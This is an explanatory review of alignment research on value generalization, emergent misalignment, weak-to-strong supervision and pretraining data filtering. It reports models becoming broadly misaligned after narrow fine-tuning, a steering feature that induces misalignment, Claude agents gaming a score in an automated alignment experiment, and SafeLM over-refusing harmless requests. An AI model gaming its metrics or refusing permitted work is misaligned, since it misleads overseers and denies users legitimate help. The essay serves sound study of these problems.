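Values are far more complex than grammatical rules, and they tend to affect one another. Training a model to be more empathetic, for example, can make it more likely to promote conspiracy theories. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia et al., 2026) tested whether a model's activations can predict such side effects before training.

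The researchers took 66 values from the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, and used four base models: Olmo-3-7B, Olmo-3-32B, Qwen-3-8B and Qwen-3-30B-A3B. Existing preference datasets had enough material on 49 of the values. For each of these 49, they trained a separate copy of each base model on 4,000 pairs of responses in which one response clearly followed the value better. They trained further copies to imitate synthetic responses that followed a single value.

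To test the copies, Liu and colleagues generated 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions, and had a language model score how well each chosen action followed a given value. Let a be the average score for value v₂ before training and a′ the score after training on value v₁, both between 0 and 1. The generalization score is then

G(v₁, v₂) = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if a′ ≥ a

G(v₁, v₂) = (a′ − a) / a if a′ < a

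G is the share of the possible improvement that happened or, if the score fell, the share of the possible decline, with a minus sign. If training a model to be candid raises its fairness score from 0.6 to 0.8, G is 0.5. If the score drops to 0.3 instead, G is −0.5.

To predict G, they had the base model write responses supporting and opposing each value. One method subtracts the average activations for the opposing responses from those for the supporting ones to get a direction called a persona vector. Another estimates the direction in which training on those responses would push the activations. If two values have similar directions, training on one should strengthen the other. The best activation-based method achieved a rank correlation of 0.45 with G, compared with 0.05 for comparing written descriptions of the values. Comparing the wording of the example responses fell between the two.

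A correlation of 0.45 is informative because Liu and colleagues could compute the predictions without running the training, using generic examples that didn't depend on the training or test data. It is also far higher than developers would get by comparing the descriptions in a constitution. But it is modest, because similarity between directions accounts for only about a fifth (0.45 squared) of the variation in how the effects rank. If both quantities were roughly bell-shaped, the method would pick the larger of two randomly chosen effects about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Liu and colleagues put the highest possible correlation for a measure of this kind at 0.89, because similarity is symmetric, while training on honesty might affect kindness more than training on kindness affects honesty.

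This experiment is about how closely a model connects two values, not how clearly it represents either one, so it doesn't show that a model would learn the more clearly represented value when the labels are ambiguous. The correlation could also arise because examples of one value often illustrate another. For example, a response that admits a mistake is both honest and humble, so a model trained on honest responses might learn humility directly from them. The same overlap would give the two values similar directions.

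Liu and colleagues also trained 64 copies of Qwen-3-8B, each on six values chosen at random from groups with different levels of similarity. They then inserted a reply that violated those values into a conversation and checked whether the model returned to following the values. Models trained on values with similar persona vectors recovered more often, with a correlation of 0.43, while similarity between the values' descriptions made no significant difference. This is evidence about persistence only within a single conversation, and it is again correlational.

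### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

A more direct test is to change which concepts a model can use and see whether it learns something different from the same data. *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation* (Casademunt, Juang et al., 2025) did this with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features that people can often interpret. The researchers identified features for an unwanted concept and removed them during fine-tuning, so the model had to fit the training data some other way.

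One task contained a misleading correlation with gender, and removing the relevant features eliminated the model's reliance on it. In another, each prompt contained two multiple-choice questions, and the model had to learn to answer only the intended one. The method succeeded in 10 of 16 versions of this task.

This is better evidence for the selection step than any of the correlations, because Casademunt and colleagues intervened on the representation and the model generalized differently. However, they removed a rival concept, whereas a developer who adds documents about honesty mostly hopes to strengthen the intended one. Both change which concept supervision is likely to select, but removing a concept is a much larger change than making another one more common. Removal also requires knowing what the rival is. Removing "what the raters believe" would be a particular problem, since an assistant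 needs to understand what people believe to help them.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also select a whole character when the developer wanted to teach only a narrow behaviour. The best-known example is *emergent misalignment*, in which narrow training leads to bad behaviour in unrelated situations. For instance, models trained on insecure code can become hostile. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect and saw it most clearly in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that training on secure code didn't have this effect.

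Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that training a model on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance also produces broad misalignment. Reinforcement learning that rewards bad advice has the same effect. Because a reward is a single number and contains much less information than a full example response, they inferred that broad misalignment is "easy to specify" and may rely on a representation the model already has. If so, training needs to supply only what work on the superficial alignment hypothesis would call a short pointer to that representation.

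To look for that representation, they trained a sparse autoencoder on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data and compared the model's features before and after fine-tuning. Out of 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 that had increased most and tested each by *steering*, or adding its direction to the model's activations. The feature with the strongest effect is most active on speech by morally questionable characters, and they named it the toxic persona. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. They explain that fine-tuning strengthens the malicious personas because those personas make the bad answers more likely, which agrees with the persona selection model.

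Steering shows that a feature can produce or suppress a behaviour, which an increase in its activity cannot. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated the analysis on four open models and found that how much a feature increased during fine-tuning did not predict how strongly it induced misalignment. Only about a fifth of the features they selected as candidates induced any misalignment. But steering with one feature in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice.

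Vetter and colleagues also looked for the source of these features in a million web documents. The features were most active on text about villains, domination, mockery and attempts to get around restrictions. Fine-tuning on such documents mostly made the models incoherent. But when a model first rewrote the documents as questions and answers, fine-tuning on them made Gemma 3 misaligned in up to 10.4% of answers, compared with 4.0% for questions and answers based on random documents. One interpretation they offer is that the rewritten examples connect an existing persona with the assistant's role. They didn't change any pretraining data, and they had to use a public corpus because the models' own training text is secret.

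Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did control pretraining in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), using a small model and artificial sequences. Every task had two acceptable kinds of answer, and they labeled one misaligned. They trained the model to give the aligned kind, then fine-tuned it to give the misaligned kind in one narrow setting. Misalignment spread further for tasks the model had learned well, and on a hard task it spread further if the pretraining data contained more misaligned examples. This is direct evidence that pretraining data can influence how later training generalizes. But the two kinds of answer were arbitrary patterns, so the result doesn't show that the model selected a malicious character.

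Real models also generalize less uniformly than they would if they had adopted a single malicious character. Askin and colleagues found that misalignment spread more easily from one topic to another than from one kind of task to another, such as from tutoring to critique. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used a model's activations on test questions before fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. These predictions accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation between questions. Much therefore depends on how the model already represents a question, though the fine-tuning data also matter.

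Fine-tuning might also make a model forget its safety training. Zhang and colleagues found broad misalignment after fine-tuning on chemistry answers written by people, including the answers other users had rated most highly. Highly rated chemistry answers are hardly evidence of a malicious character, so forgetting seems a better explanation there. But forgetting can't explain every case, because Wang and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on bad advice caused about as much misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never received safety training.

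The selected character was also easy to replace. Fine-tuning the misaligned GPT-4o on a few hundred correct examples restored its aligned behaviour, and correct health advice worked almost as well as secure code. If good characters are as easy to replace as bad ones, making a good character more salient during pretraining could help early supervision select it but would not ensure that it persists through later training.

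## Weak-to-strong experiments on concept salience

A few hundred correct examples were enough to replace a bad character in GPT-4o, but developers won't have correct examples for tasks that people can't judge. Weak-to-strong experiments imitate that situation by using a small language model in place of the human rater. The small model's labels include its mistakes, so they fit the rival concept, "what the supervisor would say", better than they fit the truth. These labels are therefore a harder test of the selection step than ambiguous data.

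### Set-up and scoring

For each task, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on correct labels to create the weak supervisor, which then labelled examples it hadn't trained on. They fine-tuned a large pretrained model, the student, on those labels. They also fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels and used its performance as a ceiling, an estimate of what the student could do with perfect supervision. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is then

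PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the weak supervisor gets 60% of test questions right, the student 66% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has gained 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 30%. A student that copied its supervisor's every answer, including the mistakes, would score 60% and have a PGR of zero.

EleutherAI points out that a positive PGR therefore depends on the student not fitting the supervisor's labels too well. Burns and colleagues found that when the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data, as it learned the supervisor's errors.

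"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" reports experiments on models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language datasets, covering subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, GPT-4 with a supervisor roughly as capable as GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the gap between the supervisor's performance and its own when trained on correct labels. Results on chess puzzles were mixed. The task closest to alignment was reward modelling, in which a model learns to predict which of several responses people prefer. Developers use such models to score an assistant's outputs during reinforcement learning. On this task, the strong models usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

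### Training on conversations before weak labels

Burns and colleagues reasoned that the student might generalize better if the task were more salient to it, and that a task can be made more salient without labels. For instance, a model trained to predict the text of online reviews develops a clear internal representation of sentiment even though nobody tells it which reviews are positive.

Burns and colleagues tried the same approach with the conversations used for reward modelling. Before giving the student any weak labels, they trained it to predict the text of every conversation and every candidate response, but left out the human rankings. This raised the PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points. When they also stopped the training on weak labels at the point where accuracy on correct labels peaked, the PGR reached about 30% to 40%. They call this early stopping "cheating" because it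 uses correct labels, which a developer who needs weak labels would not have.

The extra step also improved models trained on correct labels, so Burns and colleagues had to adjust the ceiling. Suppose it raises the student from 62% to 65% and the ceiling from 80% to 84%, while the supervisor stays at 60%. The PGR would appear to rise from 10% to 25% with the old ceiling, but only to 21% with the new one, because the student has recovered 5 of the 24 points between the supervisor and the new ceiling. Using the old ceiling would credit weak supervision with an improvement that the student would have shown with any labels. The reported gain of 10 to 20 points uses the adjusted ceiling.

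The proposal to shape earlier training data came from this experiment, because unlabelled text changed what a model later learned from flawed labels. But the experiment doesn't show which concept became more salient. The student may have formed a clearer representation of a good response, or it may only have adapted to the format of conversations with an assistant. Adjusting the ceiling doesn't rule out the second explanation, since unfamiliarity with the format might hurt performance more when the labels are wrong than when they are correct. Some of the responses also came from people or stronger models, so the text may have given the student examples of better performance than its supervisor could provide.

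### Probing after weak labels

Burns and colleagues also examined how fine-tuning on weak labels changes a model's representations. On a subset of the language tasks, linear probes trained with correct labels on the base model's final activations reached an average accuracy of 72%, while fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels reached 82%. When they first fine-tuned the model on weak labels and then trained a probe with correct ones, the probe reached 78%, closing 6 points of the 10-point gap.

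The probe also did noticeably better than the model's own answers after weak-label training. The flawed labels had made the truth easier to read inside the model than those answers would suggest. Burns and colleagues therefore suggested fine-tuning on weak labels to bring the concept out, then using a simple probe to elicit it. Their probe was trained on correct labels. A probe trained on the weak labels might also reproduce the supervisor's mistakes, so the method would probably still need some answers that people had carefully checked.

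This result fits awkwardly with the pretraining proposal, which needs a concept's salience to improve what supervision selects. The result instead shows that supervision can make a concept more salient, in the sense of being clearly represented. It also means that weak labels may still be able to select a concept that is hard to read in a base model.

### Leakage and imitation

Burns and colleagues worried about two differences between these experiments and the supervision of superhuman models. One is *pretraining leakage*. GPT-4's pretraining text probably contained questions much like those in the tests, along with good human answers. On many tasks, the largest models did about as well with only five examples in the prompt as they did after fine-tuning, and Burns and colleagues suspect that leakage helped. A superhuman model's most important knowledge might never have appeared in any text,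 which could make it harder to elicit. As a partial check, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to supervise vision models that had learned from images without any labels. These models still did much better than AlexNet, so a model doesn't always need prior exposure to labelled answers to outperform its supervisor.

The other difference is that the student had little reason to learn how a small model makes mistakes, whereas future models will probably know human mistakes well. In the experiments, larger students agreed with their supervisors' errors less often than smaller students did, but this is encouraging only if the same holds for human errors. Burns and colleagues also tried different kinds of artificial error, and their results suggested that students generalize better when the errors are hard to imitate. In Bayesian terms, the experiments may have started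 with unusually good prior odds, because the student barely had the rival concept.

Developers who add documents about honesty to the pretraining data create leakage on purpose. Leakage is a flaw in an experiment because the future model won't have had the same help. This objection no longer applies, at least for the concept of honesty, if developers give the future model the documents too. Documents can also describe an assistant that reports a flaw its users have missed, because the writer invents the flaw and so knows about it. Weak labels can't convey this when raters share a misconception, since the raters will never label an answer as "true, although we all think otherwise".

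However, nobody can write down the correct verdict on a real million-line program that no person understands. The documents can supply the concept of honest reporting, but what the model should report remains latent. The model must still extend the concept from cases people understand to cases they don't, where the human simulator and the direct translator give different answers. Deliberate placement can therefore improve the odds before training on the flawed labels begins, but it leaves the hardest part of the generalization untested.

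It also makes success harder to measure. If the documents cover the same material as the test, a high PGR may only show that the student memorized them. A fair experiment would use documents about subjects not covered by the test. It could also address the imitation problem by pretraining the student on a large amount of the supervisor's own writing, which would make the supervisor's errors easy to copy.

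### How pretraining prepares a student

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied the role of pretraining using a theorem and several hundred partly trained language models. In their mathematical model, the correct answer to an input x depends only on how far x points in a direction u. Pretraining finds a different direction, the one along which the pretraining data vary most. The closer that direction is to u, the better the student's starting point. The weak supervisor uses its own direction, which partly overlaps with u.

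A student that starts in a random direction gets nowhere. In a space with very many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to u, and for the hard tasks that Yao and colleagues consider, training makes no appreciable progress from there even with correct labels. If pretraining places the student close enough to u, the situation changes. Let w be the student's direction and L its average loss on the weak labels. Then within a certain region around u,

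⟨∇L(w), w − u⟩ ≥ μ‖w − u‖² − φ‖w − u‖

When the left side is positive, a small training step moves the student toward the truth. On the right, μ measures the pull toward u, and φ bounds how much the supervisor's errors can distort it. The pull is stronger than the distortion as long as the student's distance from u is greater than φ/μ.

From this, Yao and colleagues derive a limit on the student's expected squared distance from u after T steps. Apart from a term that vanishes in high dimensions, it is

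rᵀ (2 − 2τ) + (1 − rᵀ)(7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²)

Here rᵀ is r to the power T, where r is slightly below 1. The constant τ marks the edge of the region, δ sets the size of the training steps, and G measures the noise in them. The first term is the starting error, which fades as training continues. The error that remains depends on the step size and the supervisor's bias φ, but not on how good the pretraining was. Good pretraining is therefore a fixed advantage, like the prior in the Bayesian argument.

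The limit keeps the student inside the region, so the student ends up closer to u than any supervisor outside it. A supervisor already inside the region might be closer to u than the student is, so this doesn't prove that every student surpasses its supervisor. Yao and colleagues argue only that a weak supervisor isn't guaranteed to be inside the region.

Their simulations need a similar qualification. The supervisor's direction had a correlation of 0.5 with u. Students that started at 0.1 never caught up, while those that started at 0.7 or 0.9 did well. But a student that starts at 0.7 is closer to the truth than its supervisor before it is trained on any weak labels, and Somerstep and colleagues objected to this kind of comparison. A student that started at 0.4 is better evidence, because it began further from the truth than its supervisor and still overtook it when the learning rate was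 suitable.

For the experiments with language models, Yao and colleagues built students from 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, which are copies of each model saved at intervals during pretraining. The supervisors were one-billion-parameter models from the same families. The tasks were to predict which of two responses was more helpful or more harmless, which is much closer to the usual targets of alignment than chess is. Students built on the earliest checkpoints, such as the first 15 of Pythia, did not surpass their supervisors. Accuracy rose with later checkpoints and then levelled off, fluctuating from one checkpoint to the next.

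Yao and colleagues also trained linear probes on each checkpoint. Over the first 50 checkpoints, probe accuracy accounted for between 44% and 90% of the variation in the students' accuracy, depending on the model and the task. The checkpoint's general ability to predict text accounted for 26% to 45%. They conclude that the clarity of the representation predicts the students' accuracy better, although for OLMo on helpfulness the two measures explained almost the same share of the variation.

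This seems to support the link between representation and selection, but the correlation may partly result from the experimental setup. The main text describes the student as a linear layer on top of a frozen model, which is nearly the same as a linear probe, although an appendix mentions fine-tuning the models. If the backbone was frozen, the experiment compares two linear classifiers using the same activations, one trained on correct labels and the other on weak labels, so we would expect their results to be correlated.

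Yao and colleagues also observed pretraining without altering its data. Grammar, factual knowledge and the representation of harmlessness all improve over the same checkpoints, so the study can't separate their effects. It shows that a student model needs a lot of pretraining before it can surpass its supervisor on helpfulness and harmlessness, but not whether more text about harmlessness would reduce the amount needed.

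Other theorists disagree about how necessary pretraining is. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that weak-to-strong generalization can occur in a student that starts from random weights. Yao and colleagues accept that this is possible under particular assumptions, and claim only that pretraining is the main mechanism in language models.

In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) assume that pretraining only narrows a task's direction to a subspace of s dimensions, and that weak labels then identify the direction within it. The number of examples this takes grows as s^(3/2), regardless of how many dimensions the full input has. If pretraining narrowed the subspace from 10,000 dimensions to 100, the student would need about a thousand times fewer examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The student also keeps most of what it had learned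 about other tasks. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the student will find the direction more accurately than its supervisor did, and it assumes that the supervisor's error is already small. It explains how pretraining could reduce the number of weak labels needed, but is less useful for cases where the supervisor has a serious misconception.

### Replications and results up to 2026

EleutherAI repeated the basic experiment with open models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B on 25 language datasets. Every model scored almost perfectly on four of them. The PGR was positive on the other 21, so the effect doesn't depend on the GPT-4 family.

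EleutherAI then tried several ways of making the student rely more on what it already favoured. In one, the student relabelled its own training data and a fresh copy trained on the new labels. In others, the researchers used probes on the student's activations to replace or remove suspicious labels. None of these consistently helped. The most promising method was an extra loss term that rewards the student for confident predictions even when they contradict the labels. Burns and colleagues had used it to raise the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% for their largest student and smallest supervisor. In EleutherAI's experiments it beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, which is only weak evidence that it usually helps. However, EleutherAI's models were in a size range where Burns and colleagues had also found little effect.

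One interpretation EleutherAI offers is that ordinary weak-to-strong training already elicits nearly all of the student's knowledge about these tasks. If so, further gains would have to come from changing the student before it is trained on the weak labels, as the pretraining proposal would do. EleutherAI also warns that relying on salience is risky, because a student that repeatedly relabelled its own data might converge on whatever function is most salient to it, even if that function is unrelated to the task. It concludes that developers need a source of truth more reliable than ordinary human supervision to verify that a model has generalized as intended.

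Results on safety tasks are modest. Ye, Xiao and Hui (2025), in *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, used GPT-2 small to teach GPT-2 medium to recognize unsafe prompts. The supervisor scored 72.5%, the student 75.0% and the ceiling 86.3%, for a PGR of 18%. For toxic text, they report a PGR of 37%, but this is the share of the gap that remained. The usual formula gives 63% from their average toxicity scores (0.259 for the supervisor, 0.222 for the student and 0.200 for the ceiling). These models are far smaller than current assistants.

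The highest PGR came from a search by AI systems. In 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* described an experiment in which a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model supervised a 4-billion-parameter one on a chat dataset. Two human researchers spent seven days on the most promising existing methods and reached a PGR of 23%. Claude agents then worked for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 97%.

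Computing a PGR requires correct labels, so the agents had feedback that people supervising a superhuman model would lack, and their result doesn't mean that weak supervision is nearly solved. Anthropic also reports that the agents gamed the score in ways the researchers hadn't anticipated, and says the main bottleneck is designing metrics that agents can't overfit. According to the headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the results vanished in production. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tests weakly supervised reward models on shifted preferences, and its title suggests a similar problem. For the proposal, a student's behaviour outside its training data matters more than a high PGR on one dataset.

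### The missing experiment

A brief search found no study that made honesty or harmlessness more salient during pretraining and then trained the model on a weaker supervisor's labels, though one may exist. The closest study it found, *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), gave a small Llama model additional pretraining, fine-tuning on example solutions, or both before reinforcement learning on mathematics. The rewards were scarce, noisy or based on a majority vote among the model's own answers. Fine-tuning on examples with explicit reasoning improved generalization, with or without the additional pretraining. Preparation before weak supervision can therefore help, but correct reasoning in mathematics has no obvious rival, such as "what the raters believe", that the rewards could select instead.

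The cheese experiment also comes close because it changed the documents before fine-tuning, but its conversations contained no errors that favoured a rival. Baines and colleagues found that 2% of conflicting examples could reverse a preference instilled by documents, which is a reason to doubt that the documents would outweigh such errors.

A direct test would train three copies of one base model on equal amounts of new text. One copy would get documents about assistants that point out errors their users have missed, another would get documents about assistants that tell users what they expect to hear, and the third would get documents about an unrelated subject, such as gardening. Researchers would then train all three on labels from a supervisor with a known misconception. Each copy would need its own ceiling, measured by training it on correct labels, for the reason Burns and colleagues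 adjusted theirs. The most informative result would be accuracy on questions that the supervisor gets wrong, in subjects that none of the documents mention. The researchers would also have to test the copies before training them on the weak labels, because any difference already present could come from the documents teaching the behavior by example.

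## Filtering, tagging and scoring the pretraining data

Several groups have carried out part of such a test by training models from scratch on altered text and measuring how they behaved, though without adding labels from a weaker supervisor. A developer who finds an insult in the training data can delete it, rewrite it or label it. Deleting every insult removes the examples a model could learn the concept from, while labelling keeps them and adds information. If supervision mostly selects concepts a model already has, labelling should work better than deleting, even though deleting sounds safer.

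### Good and bad tags

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues made what was probably the first systematic comparison of ways to use feedback during pretraining. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens and tried to reduce three kinds of unwanted output: toxic language, personal information such as phone numbers, and Python code that breaks the standard style guide. An automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of code. For toxicity, they used Detoxify, a classifier trained on online comments to estimate the probability that a passage is toxic.

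The most successful method was *conditional training*. Suppose a document reads, "Thanks for the recipe. Only an idiot would use margarine." Conditional training puts a "good" tag before the first sentence and a "bad" tag before the second, because the second one's score is on the wrong side of a threshold. If xᵢ is a segment of the document and cᵢ is its tag, the model learns to maximize

log π(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …, cₙ, xₙ)

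where π is the probability that the model assigns to the whole sequence. This is ordinary text prediction on a document with some extra tokens. Since each tag comes before its segment, the model learns which sentences tend to follow "good" and which tend to follow "bad". To generate text, the researchers begin with the good tag and let the model continue. The average toxicity score of such text was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after standard pretraining, a thirteenfold reduction.

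Korbak and colleagues compared conditional training with four other methods. They also fine-tuned the toxicity and privacy models on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, to check whether each method had damaged the model's general abilities.

| Method | Treatment of low-scoring text | GLUE, toxicity models | GLUE, privacy models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pretraining | Imitates it | 72.1 | 72.1 |
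| Conditional training | Imitates it after a bad tag | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | Discards documents with poor average scores | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood training | Lowers the probability of its tokens | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Gives it less weight, relative to a predicted score | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted regression | Gives it less weight | 58.2 | 70.1 |

A network with no pretraining scored 53.4, so on the toxicity task reward-weighted regression lost most of the benefit of pretraining. It also reduced toxicity only slightly. Filtering did much better, ranking first or second at reducing unwanted output on all three tasks. But on personal information and code, it moved the model's predictions further from those of GPT-3, a much more capable model, than any other method did. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as a loss of ability.

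Korbak and colleagues didn't probe their models for toxicity, so their results don't show that tagging made the concept clearer. Tagging does let the developer select the concept by putting a single token before the text, and the model then produces the better sentences. However, the developer chooses that token, so the experiment doesn't show whether ambiguous supervision would select the same concept.

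The researchers also tested whether tags work as well when introduced late in pretraining. They gave some models standard pretraining on the first half or 90% of the data, then used conditional training for the rest. The score for personal information was 0.0013 with tags throughout, 0.0018 with tags in the second half, and 0.0023 with tags in the last tenth. Another language model then wrote prompts meant to draw out personal information and improved them over ten rounds. After all ten rounds, the model with tags throughout did as badly as a late-tagged model did after one.

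Korbak and colleagues conclude that training a model on desirable behaviour from the start is better than having it learn bad behaviour and then unlearn it. But a model with tags throughout training was also trained on two to ten times as many tagged tokens as models with tags only in a late stage, so the advantage could come from the amount of feedback rather than its timing. The gap might be larger in practice, because even the shortest late stage used a tenth of the training budget, while the fine-tuning runs they cite for comparison used less than 2%.

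A second problem is that the same scorers assigned the tags and graded the results. A model might have learned "Detoxify gives this a low score" instead of "this isn't toxic", and the reported numbers would look just as good. Under adversarial prompts, every model's scores got steadily worse, with no sign of levelling off after ten rounds.

### Rewriting harmful text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined filtering, rewriting and tagging to train SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Two classifiers scored web pages for harm from 0 (safe) to 5, and the researchers used the higher score. They kept pages that scored 0. A language model rewrote pages that scored 1 to 3, preserving the facts and explaining the harm. One page displayed a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, with a caption and an invitation to comment. The new version is a conversation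 in which a child asks about the picture and a parent explains what happened and how racism led to it.

The researchers turned pages with scores of 4 or 5 into dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely refuses and explains why. They often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or roles such as student and teacher. This adds variety, but many of the dialogues therefore attribute refusal to people in general rather than to AI assistants. Finally, they had a model rewrite the dialogues as articles about ethics, which they call moral education.

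Maini and colleagues then gave all the models the same instruction tuning, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. Afterwards, almost all attempts to get harmful answers failed. To test whether this would last, they fine-tuned the models on grade-school mathematics, which is unrelated to safety, and tried the harmful requests again. Each row of the table below adds to the row above it, except the second, which replaces the unfiltered data.

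| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered pages | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% |
| Plus harm tags, used during generation | about 8% |

Filtering alone made the model less safe than leaving the data as it was. Maini and colleagues attribute the largest gain to moral education, but by their figures it lowered the success rate by 5.1 percentage points, compared with 8.5 for the refusal dialogues and 10.2 for the rewritten pages. They added the ingredients in a fixed order, so the later ones had less of the success rate left to reduce. They would have to add each ingredient separately to find out how much it contributes.

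The refusal dialogues probably teach by example, since they show the behaviour that the test measures. The rewritten pages are better evidence that the model learned a clearer concept of harm, because they mostly explain why something is harmful. Yet much of SafeLM's safety was present before any later supervision could have selected it. Harmful prompts succeeded 11% of the time with its base model and 44% with the standard base model.

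SafeLM tags harmful text differently from Korbak and colleagues. Its training data has only one tag, which appears at random positions in harmful text, makes up 5% of that text's length, and never appears in safe text. During generation, an algorithm called SafeBeam keeps several possible continuations and checks how likely the model is to produce the tag next in each. It discards the half where the tag is most likely and chooses the most natural continuations from the rest. The tag's probability therefore serves as a harm detector, which makes use of the model's representation of harm even if the model wouldn't otherwise act on it.

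Tagging during pretraining led to a success rate of about 8%, compared with about 30% for a model that encountered the tag only during instruction tuning. Maini and colleagues take this as evidence that the association has to form early. However, the first model also appears to have been trained on the rewritten pages, refusals and moral education, while the second had standard pretraining. If so, each model should be compared with a similar one that had no tags. On that comparison, the tags reduced the success rate by about 12 points for the first model (from 20.0%) and about 9 points for the second (from 38.8%). These reductions differ much less than the two models' success rates do.

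A model can also resist attacks by refusing too much. Maini and colleagues found no such over-refusal on harmless requests that look harmful. But when *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* tested SafeLM alongside its own models, SafeLM refused 33.2% of harmless requests, about twice as many as the other models did. It was also the worst at choosing answers that complied with that paper's constitution. With different post-training, SafeLM's base model refused only 17.3% of harmless requests, but more attacks succeeded. Some of SafeLM's apparent safety may therefore have come from a general tendency to refuse.

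### Adding toxic text on purpose

Maini and colleagues think that filtering failed because a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, pursued a related idea by adding toxic text to clean data. Their reasoning begins with the fact that a model has to represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions for some concepts must overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

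Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

where vᵢ and vⱼ are directions of length 1. If E is 0, researchers can change one concept without disturbing the others. If E is close to 1, changing it also changes some other concept almost as much. In tiny models with 12 features and only four dimensions, features that were rare in the training data were highly entangled, and became less so as Li and colleagues added more examples of them. If toxicity is rare in a filtered corpus, its direction may overlap with those of common, harmless concepts, and suppressing it would then damage the model's other abilities.

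To test this on a larger scale, Li and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B on about 20 billion tokens of filtered web text, adding posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive language, in proportions from 0% to 25%. Because they changed the data themselves, they could test whether it affects how clearly a model represents a concept, which the correlation between word counts and clear representations could not establish. Linear probes detected toxic statements better in the model with 25% forum posts than in the one with none, but the average improvement was only about one percentage point. More of the model's individual components reached high accuracy, which matters because researchers can steer those components. Li and colleagues measured entanglement only in the tiny models, so they have not shown directly that toxicity became less entangled in Olmo.

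The effects on behaviour were much larger. Li and colleagues scored the toxicity of the models' continuations from 0 to 100 on ToxiGen, a collection of prompts about demographic groups. Before any steering, the model trained on clean data scored 41.4 and the one trained with 10% forum posts scored 49.5. Weakly steering both models away from toxicity as they generated text lowered the scores to 36.3 and 16.3, making the model trained with forum posts the less toxic one. Stronger steering reduced toxicity further but made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. For about the same decline in prediction, the clean model scored 19.8 and the other 8.2. With more than 10% forum posts, the scores after steering rose again but stayed below the clean model's.

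Steering requires researchers to find the toxicity direction with labelled examples, so it doesn't test whether training would select the concept. Li and colleagues also gave the models identical training on general preference data, which is a better test. Afterwards, the clean model scored 38.9 for toxicity and the model with 10% forum posts scored 27.5, even though the second model had started out more toxic. Like the cheese experiment, this suggests that earlier data can change what a model learns from the same later examples. Supervised fine-tuning showed the same pattern, but the difference was under two points (39.3 and 37.6).

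These results support a limited version of the idea that a model needs a clear concept of harm to avoid it. Exposure to toxic text made some later corrections more effective, and a clearer concept is a plausible reason. But forum posts are also more informal and conversational than the rest of the data, and Li and colleagues didn't add polite forum posts as a control. The clean data were also cleaner than ordinary web text, which may already contain enough insults for a model to learn the concept, in which case adding more would help little.

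Filtering out toxic text, like exposure to it, can lead to low toxicity. Korbak and colleagues' filtered models produced little toxic text and were among the most robust to adversarial prompts. Their results disagree with SafeLM's partly because the two studies measured different things. A courteous explanation of how to steal a car contains no toxic language, so it would pass Korbak and colleagues' test but fail the one Maini and colleagues used for SafeLM.

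### Filtering or labelling

Li and colleagues also compared their approach with two earlier methods that label each piece of training text with a toxicity score or a short description, then prompt the model for text with low toxicity. These methods scored 22.0 and 19.0 on ToxiGen, where lower is better. Training on 10% forum posts and then applying weak steering gave a better score, but the labelled models needed no steering. With only a prompt, the model trained on unlabelled forum posts scored 29.1. On a second set of prompts, the unlabelled model did better, scoring 24.8 against 28.3 and 30.1 for the labelled models. So there is decent evidence that harmful examples can be useful, but less evidence that labelling them is better than leaving them unlabelled and correcting the model later.

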